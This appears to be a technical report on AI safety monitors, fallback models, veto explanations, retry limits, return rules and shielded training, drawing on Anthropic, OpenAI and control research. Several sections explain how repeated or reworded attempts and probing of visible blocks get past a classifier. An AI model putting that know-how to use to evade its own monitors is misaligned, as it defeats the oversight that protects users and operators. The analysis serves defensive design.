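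Anthropic's test results show how a visible fallback helps with this. The *System Card* (2026) gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, which is the same model without some of the safeguards. Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable scored 84.3%. Anthropic could also report that 20.9% of Fable's attempts had triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% alone, so readers can see that part of Fable's score belongs to Opus. With a hidden limit, an evaluator would have only Fable's 84.3%.

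Within two days of the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now be seen to fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (statement in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives. It called choosing the invisible one "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The new version was likely to block more harmless requests while the classifiers improved. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

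Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to describe the visible fallback, and removed the 0.03% estimate along with the old policy. The revised card gives no new estimate, and the 0.03% figure is not an estimate of the share of requests that the visible safeguard blocks.

The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits made the generator, Mythos 5, fail repeatedly in its reasoning, with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". This somewhat resembles windup, since the model kept working on the task while the limits interfered with its attempts. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the limits. In interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the visible version, though it still expressed some concerns. Anthropic describes the model as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports, so these preferences are weak evidence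 about its welfare. Whatever caused the reasoning failures, they are a practical warning against interfering with a model while it works instead of stopping it and handing over.

By September, Anthropic had measured few false positives in this category, which suggests that the visible safeguard did not keep blocking large numbers of legitimate requests. But the number could also be low because requests in this category are rare, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifier is wrong when a machine-learning researcher asks a difficult question.

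### Silence, a label or an explanation

A designer can tell the model and the user nothing about a veto, name its category, or explain what caused it. The best argument for telling them nothing is the one Anthropic makes for invisible safeguards, that an attacker who can't tell whether a safeguard fired can't tell which rewording got past it. The operator can then use a smaller safety margin and interfere with fewer harmless requests. This argument is strongest when the category is rare, the attackers are skilled and a slightly worse answer does little damage.

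But silence also hides the monitor's mistakes. Suppose a student asks Fable to speed up a small training program, and a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the code. The student may conclude that the idea was bad and abandon it. They have no reason to complain, so the operator never hears of the false positive and may believe the safeguard rarely makes them. Users who learn of the policy may suspect that every poor answer was deliberately weakened. A determined attacker can still test the system by comparing its answers with work of known quality, although this takes longer than reading a refusal.

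A category label solves part of this. A biologist who sees "bio" knows that the veto concerned the subject and not, say, the length of the file, and can apply to the programme for verified life scientists. Anthropic returns one of five labels with a short explanation that adds little, such as that the request could enable cyber harm. But one label, "general harms", covers everything outside the other four, and some refusals have no category. In either case, the user learns only that a block occurred.

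People can also collect and report examples of visible blocks, which they could not have done with the hidden limits. Interconnects noted that examples of Fable's cybersecurity and biology blocks were spreading online within days of its launch. These examples showed outsiders where the classifier was going wrong. They may not have caused the August update described in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), because Anthropic had already promised to improve precision.

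A full explanation would name the passage that triggered the veto and the rule it matched. This helps honest users most, because they can fix the problem or show that the monitor misread them, but it could also help attackers evade the monitor. For child safety, the Fable 5.1 system prompt instructs the model to state the principle behind a refusal but not which cues it noticed or where the line is, because describing the line teaches people how to get around it. This instruction also covers the model's reasoning.

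How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on how the monitor works. Suppose a request has ten passages and one of them triggers the veto. A user who is told only that the request was blocked can find that passage by testing half of the remaining passages at a time, which takes at most four attempts. An explanation would make these attempts unnecessary. An attacker can automate them, but a doctor in a hurry may give up after the first, so withholding the explanation hinders the doctor more than the attacker. If the monitor instead judges the meaning of the whole request, there may be thousands of ways to rephrase it, and an explanation of what made it look dangerous could save an attacker weeks.

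The operator can also make probing expensive without hiding anything. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This is practical only where false positives are rare, because otherwise many honest customers would pay for Anthropic's mistakes.

These arguments favour telling the user, the auditor and the generator different things. The user should learn that a veto occurred, its category, which model answered and how to contest the decision. For malicious code, the Fable 5.1 system prompt already lets the model suggest sending feedback with the thumbs-down button. The auditor needs the score, the threshold and the text that triggered the veto. The generator needs to be told what happened to its output, especially whether an action took effect, and who wrote any substitute. It should not receive details that the operator wants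 to keep from the user, because a persistent user may get it to repeat anything in its context.

When the trigger is in a file, a web page or a stored memory, it is usually safe for the notice to name that source to any user, without quoting the passage. Someone who asked for a summary of a folder could then remove the toxicology report that triggered the monitor and try again. An attacker would learn only what they could have found with a few tests.

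## Limit retries and decide when the first model returns

A retry immediately returns control to the generator, often before anyone has checked whether the danger has passed. This happens when a user removes a flagged file and tries again, or when a monitor rejects an agent's command and the generator proposes another. Whether control returns after one second or one hour, the designer has to decide how many more attempts to allow the generator, because the monitor sometimes makes mistakes.

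### How retries get past a monitor

Suppose a monitor checks each draft separately and wrongly approves any given harmful draft with probability *α*. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* shows why this error rate stops being a guarantee once the generator can retry. In its example, every available action is unsafe, and the monitor tests each one with a separate noisy measurement. The generator submits the actions in turn, and the system carries out the first one that passes. The monitor rejects all *k* of them with probability (1 − *α*)ᵏ, so the probability that an unsafe action gets through is

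P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ

If *α* is 0.05, this gives 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. Even a generator that isn't trying to evade the monitor can get past it by continuing to produce different candidates, as language models normally do when software asks them to try again.

The formula assumes the monitor's errors are independent. If they are fully dependent, the monitor approves either all the candidates or none, so extra tries add no risk. In the worst case, no two errors coincide, so their probabilities add up to *kα*, with a maximum of 1.

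| Tries | Fully dependent errors | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

For text, the more a retry changes the draft, the less its result depends on the earlier one. A classifier with a fixed rule gives the same text the same score every time, so resending an identical draft can't change the result. Anthropic warns developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. A reworded draft is a partly new test. An operator can measure the effect of rewording by having a model reword each of several hundred harmful drafts ten times, then counting how many drafts have at least one version that passes.

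The table describes a generator that produces nothing but harmful drafts. Most generators also produce harmless ones, and a harmless draft that passes ends the retries. If a share *b* of drafts is harmful and the monitor never blocks a harmless one, the probability that unlimited retries end in a harmful output is

*bα* / (*bα* + 1 − *b*)

The next table applies this with *α* at 5% and independent errors.

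| Share of drafts that are harmful | Harmful output after one try | Up to three tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 12% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 14% | 83% |

Retries do the most damage when nearly every draft is harmful, for example because an attacker has persuaded the generator to help. When only half the drafts are harmful, retries roughly double the small risk that one gets through, and they usually produce a usable answer. This fits the earlier experiment with Qwen's streaming monitor, in which retries made far more replies safe than having no monitor did. A designer should also compare retries with sending a fixed refusal after the first veto, which is safer whenever a refusal does no harm.

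### Certify the whole set of outputs

The paper's repair is to have the monitor approve a set of actions that are safe in the current situation before the generator chooses. If the generator's choice is in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The set is *setwise sound* if it contains no unsafe action.

The paper proves that the worst possible generator gets an unsafe action through with exactly the probability that the set contains one. Such a generator can identify and choose any unsafe action in the set, but no number of attempts will help if the set contains none. The monitor therefore has one chance to err at each decision, however many candidates the generator tries.

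Over a whole run, this gives the bound Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η* from the discussion of guarantees. If the monitor computes the set with a fixed rule and no random sampling, every *ε*ₜ is zero, and the bound is just Γ, the risk of a wrong estimate of the situation, plus *η*, the risk in the design-time proof.

The rule has to allow for everything the monitor doesn't know. If *C* is the set of situations it can't rule out, the allowed actions are those that are safe in all of them:

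*A*(*C*) = the intersection of *A*_safe(*x*) over every *x* in *C*

For example, suppose the shopping agent's account holds $2,600 and must stay above $2,000. If pending charges are at most $200, the set contains every payment of up to $400. If the agent proposes fifty larger payments, none will pass. If pending charges could reach $700, no payment is safe in every case, so the set is empty and the fallback takes over. A better estimate of the charges would allow more payments without adding risk.

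Estimates can also contain a hidden selection effect. A monitor that estimates 13 quantities, each with 95% confidence, gets all of them right only 51% of the time if the errors are independent. The confidence level has to apply to all the quantities together, both at each step and over the whole run.

The bound also depends on the *no-bypass* condition, the earlier premise that no path goes around the gate. The generator's output may not add to the set of approved actions, but it may narrow the set by recommending some of them over others. The proof covers a single gate. An agent with one check on payments and another on emails needs a new analysis because the two checks may receive different information.

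A text classifier can't realistically meet this standard for free text. It implicitly approves every text that scores below its threshold, and that set is sound only if it contains no harmful text. Attackers found at least one serious weakness in each of the four designs that Anthropic compared for its newer classifiers. The paper concludes that testing sampled actions one at a time "is not a gate".

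Setwise approval is still possible where the choices are limited. People can review a menu of twenty stored replies, and software can restrict a tool call to approved recipients and amounts. For free text, the designer can limit the number of tries and tighten the test to match. Under the worst-case bound *kα*, keeping the total risk below 5% over ten tries requires an error rate of 0.5% per try. Reaching that rate usually requires lowering the veto threshold, which produces more false positives. The 0.5% must also hold for the harmful drafts that are hardest to detect, not just on average over a test set, because retries tend to end on whichever draft the monitor handles worst.

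### Retry blindly or with a reason

A *blind retry* runs the generator again without giving it the reason its draft failed. This works when the problem arose by chance in sampling, such as an unnecessary detail that most drafts would leave out, but it wastes attempts when the generator would write the same thing every time.

The alternative is to tell the generator why its draft was blocked, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it blocks a command. The formula for unlimited tries shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose half of the drafts are harmful and the monitor misses 5% of those, so blind retries end with a harmful draft being released 4.8% of the time. If the generator responds to the reason by removing the dangerous part, and only a tenth of new drafts are harmful, the figure falls to 0.6%. If it instead rewords the dangerous part, and the monitor then misses half of the harmful drafts,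 the figure rises to 33%.

The reason should therefore describe what the output must no longer do, without quoting the words that triggered the veto. Telling a generator "the phrase in line four scored 0.91" helps it disguise the content more than telling it "Remove the instructions for extracting the toxin" does. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* similarly advises users whose answers were withheld that they can try a narrower request, such as one that asks how to fix a security flaw but not how to exploit it. The page adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

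An operator can check whether a new draft disguises rejected content by giving the monitor both drafts. If the new draft contains the same procedure in different words, the monitor should reject it even if the draft scores low on its own.

The operator also has to decide which attempts count toward the limit. Anthropic advises developers to limit retries per request, not per turn or session, because one turn can produce several refusals when an agent has subagents. This helps availability because every refused request can then be retried on the fallback model. A safety limit on the generator has to count attempts across all subagents working on the same task. If an agent starts 20 subagents and each may try three times, the generator gets 60 attempts. If all 60 are harmful and the monitor misses each with an independent 5% probability, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%.

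The worst-case bound gives a workable limit. If the operator accepts a 2% risk for a task and the monitor misses 0.5% of the hardest harmful drafts, the generator can make four attempts. The fallback should take over after the fourth veto. For an irreversible action, one attempt may be enough.

### Reverse switching and chattering

The designer needs a rule for ending the override. In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the advanced controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. An automatic return, or *reverse switch*, restores the advanced controller sooner but can cause chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between the two controllers.

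If the generator returns as soon as the condition for a veto no longer holds, control can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the generator starts in control and the monitor scores six successive turns 0.62, 0.48, 0.55, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.20. With a single threshold of 0.5, control switches at every turn.

There are two standard remedies. *Hysteresis* uses one threshold for leaving the generator and a lower one for returning to it. A *minimum dwell time* keeps the fallback in control for a set period after each switch to it. The table shows which model answers each turn.

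| Turn | Score | Single threshold of 0.5 | Out at 0.5, back at 0.3 | Single threshold, at least three turns on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 2 | 0.48 | Generator | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 0.55 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 4 | 0.47 | Generator | Fallback | Generator |
| 5 | 0.53 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 6 | 0.20 | Generator | Generator | Fallback |
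| Switches | | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Hysteresis reduces six switches to two, which leaves fewer chances to lose context, but the fallback then answers turns 2 and 4, which the generator would otherwise have answered. The dwell time prevents a quick return, but the return can still be badly timed. Control returns to the generator at turn 4, when the score has barely fallen, and the fallback is then kept in control at turn 6, when the score is low. The two methods can be combined so that control returns only when the dwell time has ended and the score is below the lower threshold. Neither should delay a switch to the fallback.

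The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the score's ordinary fluctuation, which an operator can measure on recorded conversations that stay on one subject. In this example, a return threshold of 0.45 would have worked as well as 0.3, because the scores that caused the chattering were 0.48 and 0.47.

A second reason for a lower return threshold is that a veto justifies some suspicion on the next turn. In the earlier example with a million requests, 0.01% of all requests were harmful, compared with about 2% of the vetoed ones, so a vetoed request was roughly 200 times as likely to be harmful as the average request. But about 98% of those vetoes were false positives, so an override that lasted for days would mostly penalize people who had asked for nothing dangerous.

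A dwell time also limits retries. Suppose a user repeats a harmful request in all 20 turns of a conversation, and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt. If every turn goes to the generator first, at least one attempt succeeds 64% of the time. If each veto keeps the fallback in control for nine turns, the generator answers only at turns 1, 10 and 19, and the probability falls to 14%. The user can get around this limit by opening a new conversation, unless the operator also counts vetoes by account.

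### The return rule in the Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues designed return rules for machines whose advanced controller is a neural network. At minimum, the veto condition must be false before the system returns control to the network. To avoid chattering, they make the return rule stricter in one of two ways.

One is to simulate the network in control for the next *T* steps, and return only if no veto would occur in that time. The other is to return when the machine is far enough from the boundary at which a veto would occur. They used the second rule for a small rover that drives to a target among obstacles, with a backup that brakes, turns to a safe heading and moves off. The rover's network regains control when

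*l* ≥ *m v*_max Δ + *d*_safe + *d*_brake + *e*

Here *l* is the shortest distance any of the rover's sensors measures. With *m* at 5, a top speed *v*_max of 0.8 metres a second and a time step Δ of 0.1 seconds, the first term is 0.4 metres. The safety distance *d*_safe and the braking distance from top speed *d*_brake are 0.2 metres each, and *e* adds a centimetre for obstacles between the sensors. The network therefore gets control back at 0.81 metres. At top speed, it loses control when its next command would bring the rover closer than 0.41 metres. This 40-centimetre gap is the hysteresis, and it guarantees at least four steps without another veto.

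The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. It was in control for a total of 70,974 steps, an average of about 16 seconds in each of those 456 runs.

Phan and colleagues tested the other rule, which uses simulation, on an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup can only switch the pump off, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The network regained control if the simulation showed no veto within 10 time units. They deliberately used a poorly trained network, and the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. They were also retraining the network whenever the backup was in control, so these results are weak evidence about the return rule by itself. They found that the exact values of *T* and the required distance made little difference.

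They also state that the return rule doesn't affect safety. That holds for the rover because the monitor reliably checks every command after the return. A text monitor misses some harmful outputs, so each return creates another chance for one to get through. The safety case for a language model should therefore include the return rule, along with the threshold and the retry limit.

Text allows only a partial version of the simulation, because nobody can predict what the user will write next. While the fallback answers, the operator could have the generator draft a reply to each message without sending it, and return control to the generator after three drafts in a row pass the monitor. If the monitor misses a harmful draft, nobody is harmed directly, because the draft isn't sent. But the operator pays to run two models, and three harmless drafts don't show that the fourth will be harmless.

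### One message, one hour or the user's choice

ChatGPT and Claude have used very different return rules. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could pass sensitive or emotional messages to a more careful model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the routing worked message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder noted that users who didn't ask had no obvious sign of a switch. Paying subscribers complained of "silent overrides", and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the router off.

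Routing each message separately limits a false positive to one answer, but it makes chattering, or rapid switching between models, more likely. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, gives an example from 48 exchanges. A plain request to distil the previous reply stayed on GPT-5. When the user praised the model by a pet name and then made the same request, the request went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The data come from one pseudonymous user, and the surrounding conversation may have influenced the router, but the example shows how switching near a boundary can look to a user.

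A router that scores each message separately can also return control to the first model too early. Suppose someone writes that they can't go on, and the more careful model replies. If their next message only asks for help with a letter to their sister, the router may give it a low score, even though the letter might be a goodbye.

Claude's apps go to the other extreme and leave the model picker on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again. This resembles the original Simplex rule, with the user re-enabling the controller. It prevents automatic chattering and makes the current model visible. But a user who asks one question about toxins and then spends an afternoon on a spreadsheet may stay on the weaker model without thinking to change it. The user who switches back may also be someone trying to misuse Fable. Fable's classifiers still check every request after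 the switch, so that user can try again but can't avoid the checks by switching.

Anthropic's automatic fallback for developers uses what the company calls *sticky routing*. The server records which model answered after the veto and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. It identifies the conversation by a *hash*, a short code computed from the text so far, and doesn't store the messages themselves. Anthropic says sticky routing is meant to avoid paying, on every turn, for an attempt that the classifier would predictably block again.

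A developer can't rely on sticky routing as a dwell time, because Anthropic describes it as best-effort and warns that the server may try the original model again at any time. When the hour ends, the server doesn't check whether the subject has changed. A developer who needs a fixed period has to keep the record in their own software. Anthropic's developer toolkit has an object for this, which keeps follow-up requests on the model that accepted the conversation. Anthropic also advises developers who write their own retry code to stay on the fallback model for later turns.

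### When the old request stays in the conversation

Returning to Fable often fails because the classifiers read the whole conversation, including the request that caused the veto. Suppose the monitor vetoes a toxicology question at turn 3, Opus answers it, and the user switches back to Fable at turn 4 to ask for a packing list. The classifiers would read the packing request along with turn 3 and its answer, and may well fire again. Anthropic warns users about this.

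The monitor's score may never fall after an override, because the request that triggered it stays in the conversation, whereas an aircraft that climbs away from a mountain is no longer in danger. Hysteresis makes this worse because it sets the threshold for returning to the first model below the threshold for overriding it. If the old request alone keeps the score at 0.6 and the return threshold is 0.3, waiting won't bring the first model back, and the fallback will handle the rest of the conversation.

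The monitor has to score exactly what the generator will receive. If it ignored the vetoed turn, the generator would read text that the monitor hasn't checked. A user could then place a harmful request in turn 3, accept the veto, and write "now answer my earlier question" in turn 4, which would violate the no-bypass condition.

To return control safely, the software therefore has to change the context for both the first model and the monitor. It can remove the vetoed request and the replies that depend on it, have the monitor score what remains, and return control if the score is low enough. Removing those turns loses nothing useful for the packing list. If the user's later questions depend on the toxicology answer, the conversation hasn't moved on and should stay with the fallback. The app could offer the return as a button that starts a new conversation with Fable from the last unflagged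 turn.

For an agent that handles money or files, a measured condition may be enough to decide when the first model returns. The shopping agent could regain control once the bank confirms that the risky order is cancelled and the balance is $200 above the limit. The old order can stay in the conversation because the monitor checks the account, not the text.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's router within days of Turley's statement. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 so that it matched its slower reasoning model in handling signs of distress. The router then sent sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. ChatGPT still named the model only when asked. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o, the older model that many of the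 complaining users preferred.

By late November 2026, OpenAI's page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described automatic switching when a user reaches a usage limit, and extra checks for some biological and cybersecurity requests, but it didn't mention a router for sensitive subjects. OpenAI may still use the router, since the page mainly helps people choose a model.

OpenAI also lets ChatGPT carry information about risk from one conversation to the next, which addresses the problem of the letter to the sister. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes *safety summaries*, which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time, and only when they are relevant to a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that ran over several conversations, safe responses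 from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A wrong note could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone until the note expires.

OpenAI first handled cybersecurity risks by switching models and later moved towards holding the answer. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, it sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain the original model by verifying their identity. This rule for returning to the first model depends on who the user is, so it works even if the subject never changes. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

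OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the stricter safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. To reduce friction for harmless users, OpenAI let them retry on a less capable model. In a help page from around the launch, OpenAI explained that the system holds the answer during an extra check, and that the user can choose to send the request to the faster GPT-5.6 Luna instead. OpenAI also promised that this control would not switch models silently. The current version of the page still describes the check but no longer mentions the faster model.

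The earlier page also said that if an account sent many potentially risky requests, the extra checks could temporarily apply to everything it sent to the two larger models, even requests unrelated to biology or security. New risky activity could extend this period. In control terms, this is a dwell time that restarts, and it keeps users from avoiding the checks by opening a new conversation. The drawback is that a security researcher's legitimate work may slow even their recipe requests for days. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* goes further, saying that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

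With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a way to make the model stricter without handing the conversation to another model. The *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary. For users flagged as potentially high-risk, Astra declines a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad ends. Because the same model continues the conversation, it keeps its context, and there is no second model to switch back from when the flag ends. But an attacker who can get past Astra's ordinary refusals may also be able to get past the stricter ones, because both come from the same model. The operator therefore still needs a separate monitor and a limit on how often that attacker can try.

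## Decide whether the model trains with the monitor present

After a veto, the operator has a record of the request, the generator's draft and the category that triggered the monitor. The developer can use these records to train the next version of the generator, or let the monitor override the generator during training. Training affects all later conversations, while a veto notice in the context affects only one. Training could make the generator safer even without the monitor, or produce a generator that is safe only while the monitor is running.

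Control researchers have studied this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more of a numerical reward. A *shield* is a monitor that prevents unsafe actions while the program learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields from formal safety rules and a rough model of the machine. In one example, a valve that fills a 100-litre water tank must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres a second can flow in, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

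Some shields give the program a list of safe actions to choose from. Others let it propose any action and replace the unsafe ones, as a veto does. When a shield replaces an action, the machine carries out a different action from the one the program proposed, and the designer has to decide which of the two goes into the training record.

### What to record after an override

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of record. Suppose a warehouse cart is learning how fast to take a corner. Going slowly earns 5 points and going fast earns 8 if the corner is clear, but hitting someone loses 100. The shield makes the cart go slowly whenever a person is near. The table shows what the cart learns about corners with a person nearby if it proposes both speeds many times.

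| What the software records when the shield replaces "fast" | Learned value of "fast" | Learned value of "slow" | Likely choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, no penalty | 5 | 5 | Either |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 2 | 3 | 5 | Slow |
| The executed action | No data | 5 | Unclear |
| The proposed action with a penalty, and the executed action | 3 | 5 | Slow |

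Without a penalty, both proposals earn 5 points, so training doesn't favor the slow one. A program that proposes each one half the time never hits anyone while the shield is on, but averages −47.5 points once the shield is off. If only the executed action is recorded instead, the program gets no data on going fast near a person. A neural network may then propose going fast there too, based on what it learned at clear corners, where going fast earns more.

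A penalty helps only if it is large enough. Suppose the shield steers the cart expertly around the person and earns 9 points, more than the program can earn by going slowly. With a penalty of 2, proposing the dangerous speed still earns 7, so the program learns to trigger the shield. In this one-step example, the designer needs

penalty > reward when the shield acts − reward for the program's own best safe action

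which here means more than 4 points. Penalties can also reduce performance. In one of the mazes that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only a version without a penalty found the best route.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records using five learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. On a simulated drone, recording the proposed action with a penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action made results worse when the shield substituted a random safe action, but helped when the shield made the smallest change that made the action safe. They suggest this is because some algorithms assume the current policy chose every recorded action, which is less plausible the more the shield changes the action.

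### When the program depends on the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues warned that their shields had to stay on after training. Without a penalty for unsafe actions, a program never has to learn to avoid them, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even with a penalty, the final policy may still include unsafe actions.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how often this dependence arises. They trained 880 programs to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each with and without the monitor. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres a second, and the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the two got closer. Some versions of the monitor simulated whether the backup could still recover, and others used a boundary calculated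 in advance. The table gives results for PPO, a common learning algorithm, averaged over ten training runs.

| Docking task and monitor | Penalty for interventions | Docked with the monitor | Docked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulated recovery | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulated recovery | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulated recovery | No | 50% | 44% |
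| Three dimensions, simulated recovery | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions, calculated boundary | No | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, calculated boundary | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always risks making a program dependent on the monitor, but doesn't always do so. Even with the same settings, whether a program became dependent could vary with the random numbers at the start of training. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

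In the last two rows, the success rates barely change without the monitor, so a designer who checks only those rates would miss that the programs trained without a penalty depend on it. With the monitor removed, those programs broke the speed limits about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. The programs trained with a penalty broke them about once in 703 steps.

Across all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train without a monitor and penalise actual violations. That works in simulation, where a crash does no damage. When training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a monitor and penalising each intervention.

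Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a larger effect in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using a filter that changed each command only as much as safety required and a penalty that grew with the size of the change. They tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Reached the goal with the filter | Reached the goal without it |
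|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter off, the robot trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than one that had never had a filter. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence. Yang and colleagues then had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs with no filter running, which saves computation and avoids problems with noisy sensors. But in simulation, even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

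Dependence may also fade if the designer removes the shield gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), one version of the program lost its shield after 1,000 practice runs, and another used it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The program whose shield was removed gradually performed as well as one that kept its shield. Gradual removal lets the program experience some of its own mistakes while the shield still prevents others. A developer could do the same with a programming agent in a sandbox, where deleting a file does no harm.

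### Correcting a controller after a switch

The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the neural network while the backup controls the machine. The network keeps proposing commands, which the machine doesn't carry out. Software simulates the result of each command one step ahead and gives the command a large penalty if it would have required a switch to the backup.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. One recorded the backup's safe command whenever the network proposed an unsafe one. The other recorded the unsafe proposal with a penalty, then used the backup to end the attempt safely. After a million training steps, they tested both sets of networks from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained only on safe commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every test, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps, while those trained with penalties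 never did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms and when random safe commands replaced the backup's.

They then retrained the rover's network on data from its use. The table shows how the network performed without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed the backup | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
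| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Three million more steps of the original training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that the rover met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a new course.

Phan and colleagues considered training the network to copy the backup's commands, but they preferred penalties because copying could make the network perform as poorly as the backup. Likewise, a Fable model trained on Opus's replies to vetoed requests might learn Opus's limitations along with its caution.

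### Accepting a permanent shield

If the shield will always be on, dependence may not matter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a program can train with no knowledge of the filter and lose nothing by it. If its policy comes within *ε* of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then

*V*_filtered(*s*) ≥ *V*\*_safe(*s*) − *ε*

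Here *V*_filtered(*s*) is the expected reward from state *s* with the filter on, and *V*\*_safe(*s*) is the most that any safe policy could earn.

The proof requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set and changes no others. It also requires that the same filter run in training and in use, and that the environment not change. None of these conditions holds for a text monitor. It misses some unsafe outputs and flags some safe ones, operators retrain it, and users change what they ask.

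Research from 2026 mostly follows this approach, treating the policy and the filter as one system. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and evaluates the policy together with its filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the monitor and its penalty from training worsened results on three control tasks, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

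A program can also need fewer corrections as it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car early in training and far fewer later. That drop doesn't show how the car would drive without the filter.

### Vetoes as training data for a language model

Each of the four records has a counterpart in text. Suppose a user asks about nerve agents, the monitor vetoes Fable's draft, Opus writes a careful answer, and the user clicks thumbs-up. Crediting that rating to Fable's draft repeats the cart's mistake of rewarding a dangerous proposal for a safe outcome. Training Fable on Opus's answer matches recording the executed action, and it gives Fable no signal that its draft was wrong. Marking the draft as a bad example matches applying the penalty.

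The experiments favour penalties, but their monitors rarely penalised safe behaviour. In the earlier example with a million requests, about 5,000 of the 5,100 vetoes were false positives. A developer who used every veto as a bad example would train the generator to avoid about 50 harmless answers for each harmful one. The generator might then refuse most toxicology questions by itself. If the monitor checks only replies, it would not flag these refusals, so the fallback to Opus would not run, and a student who used to get an answer that way would get none.

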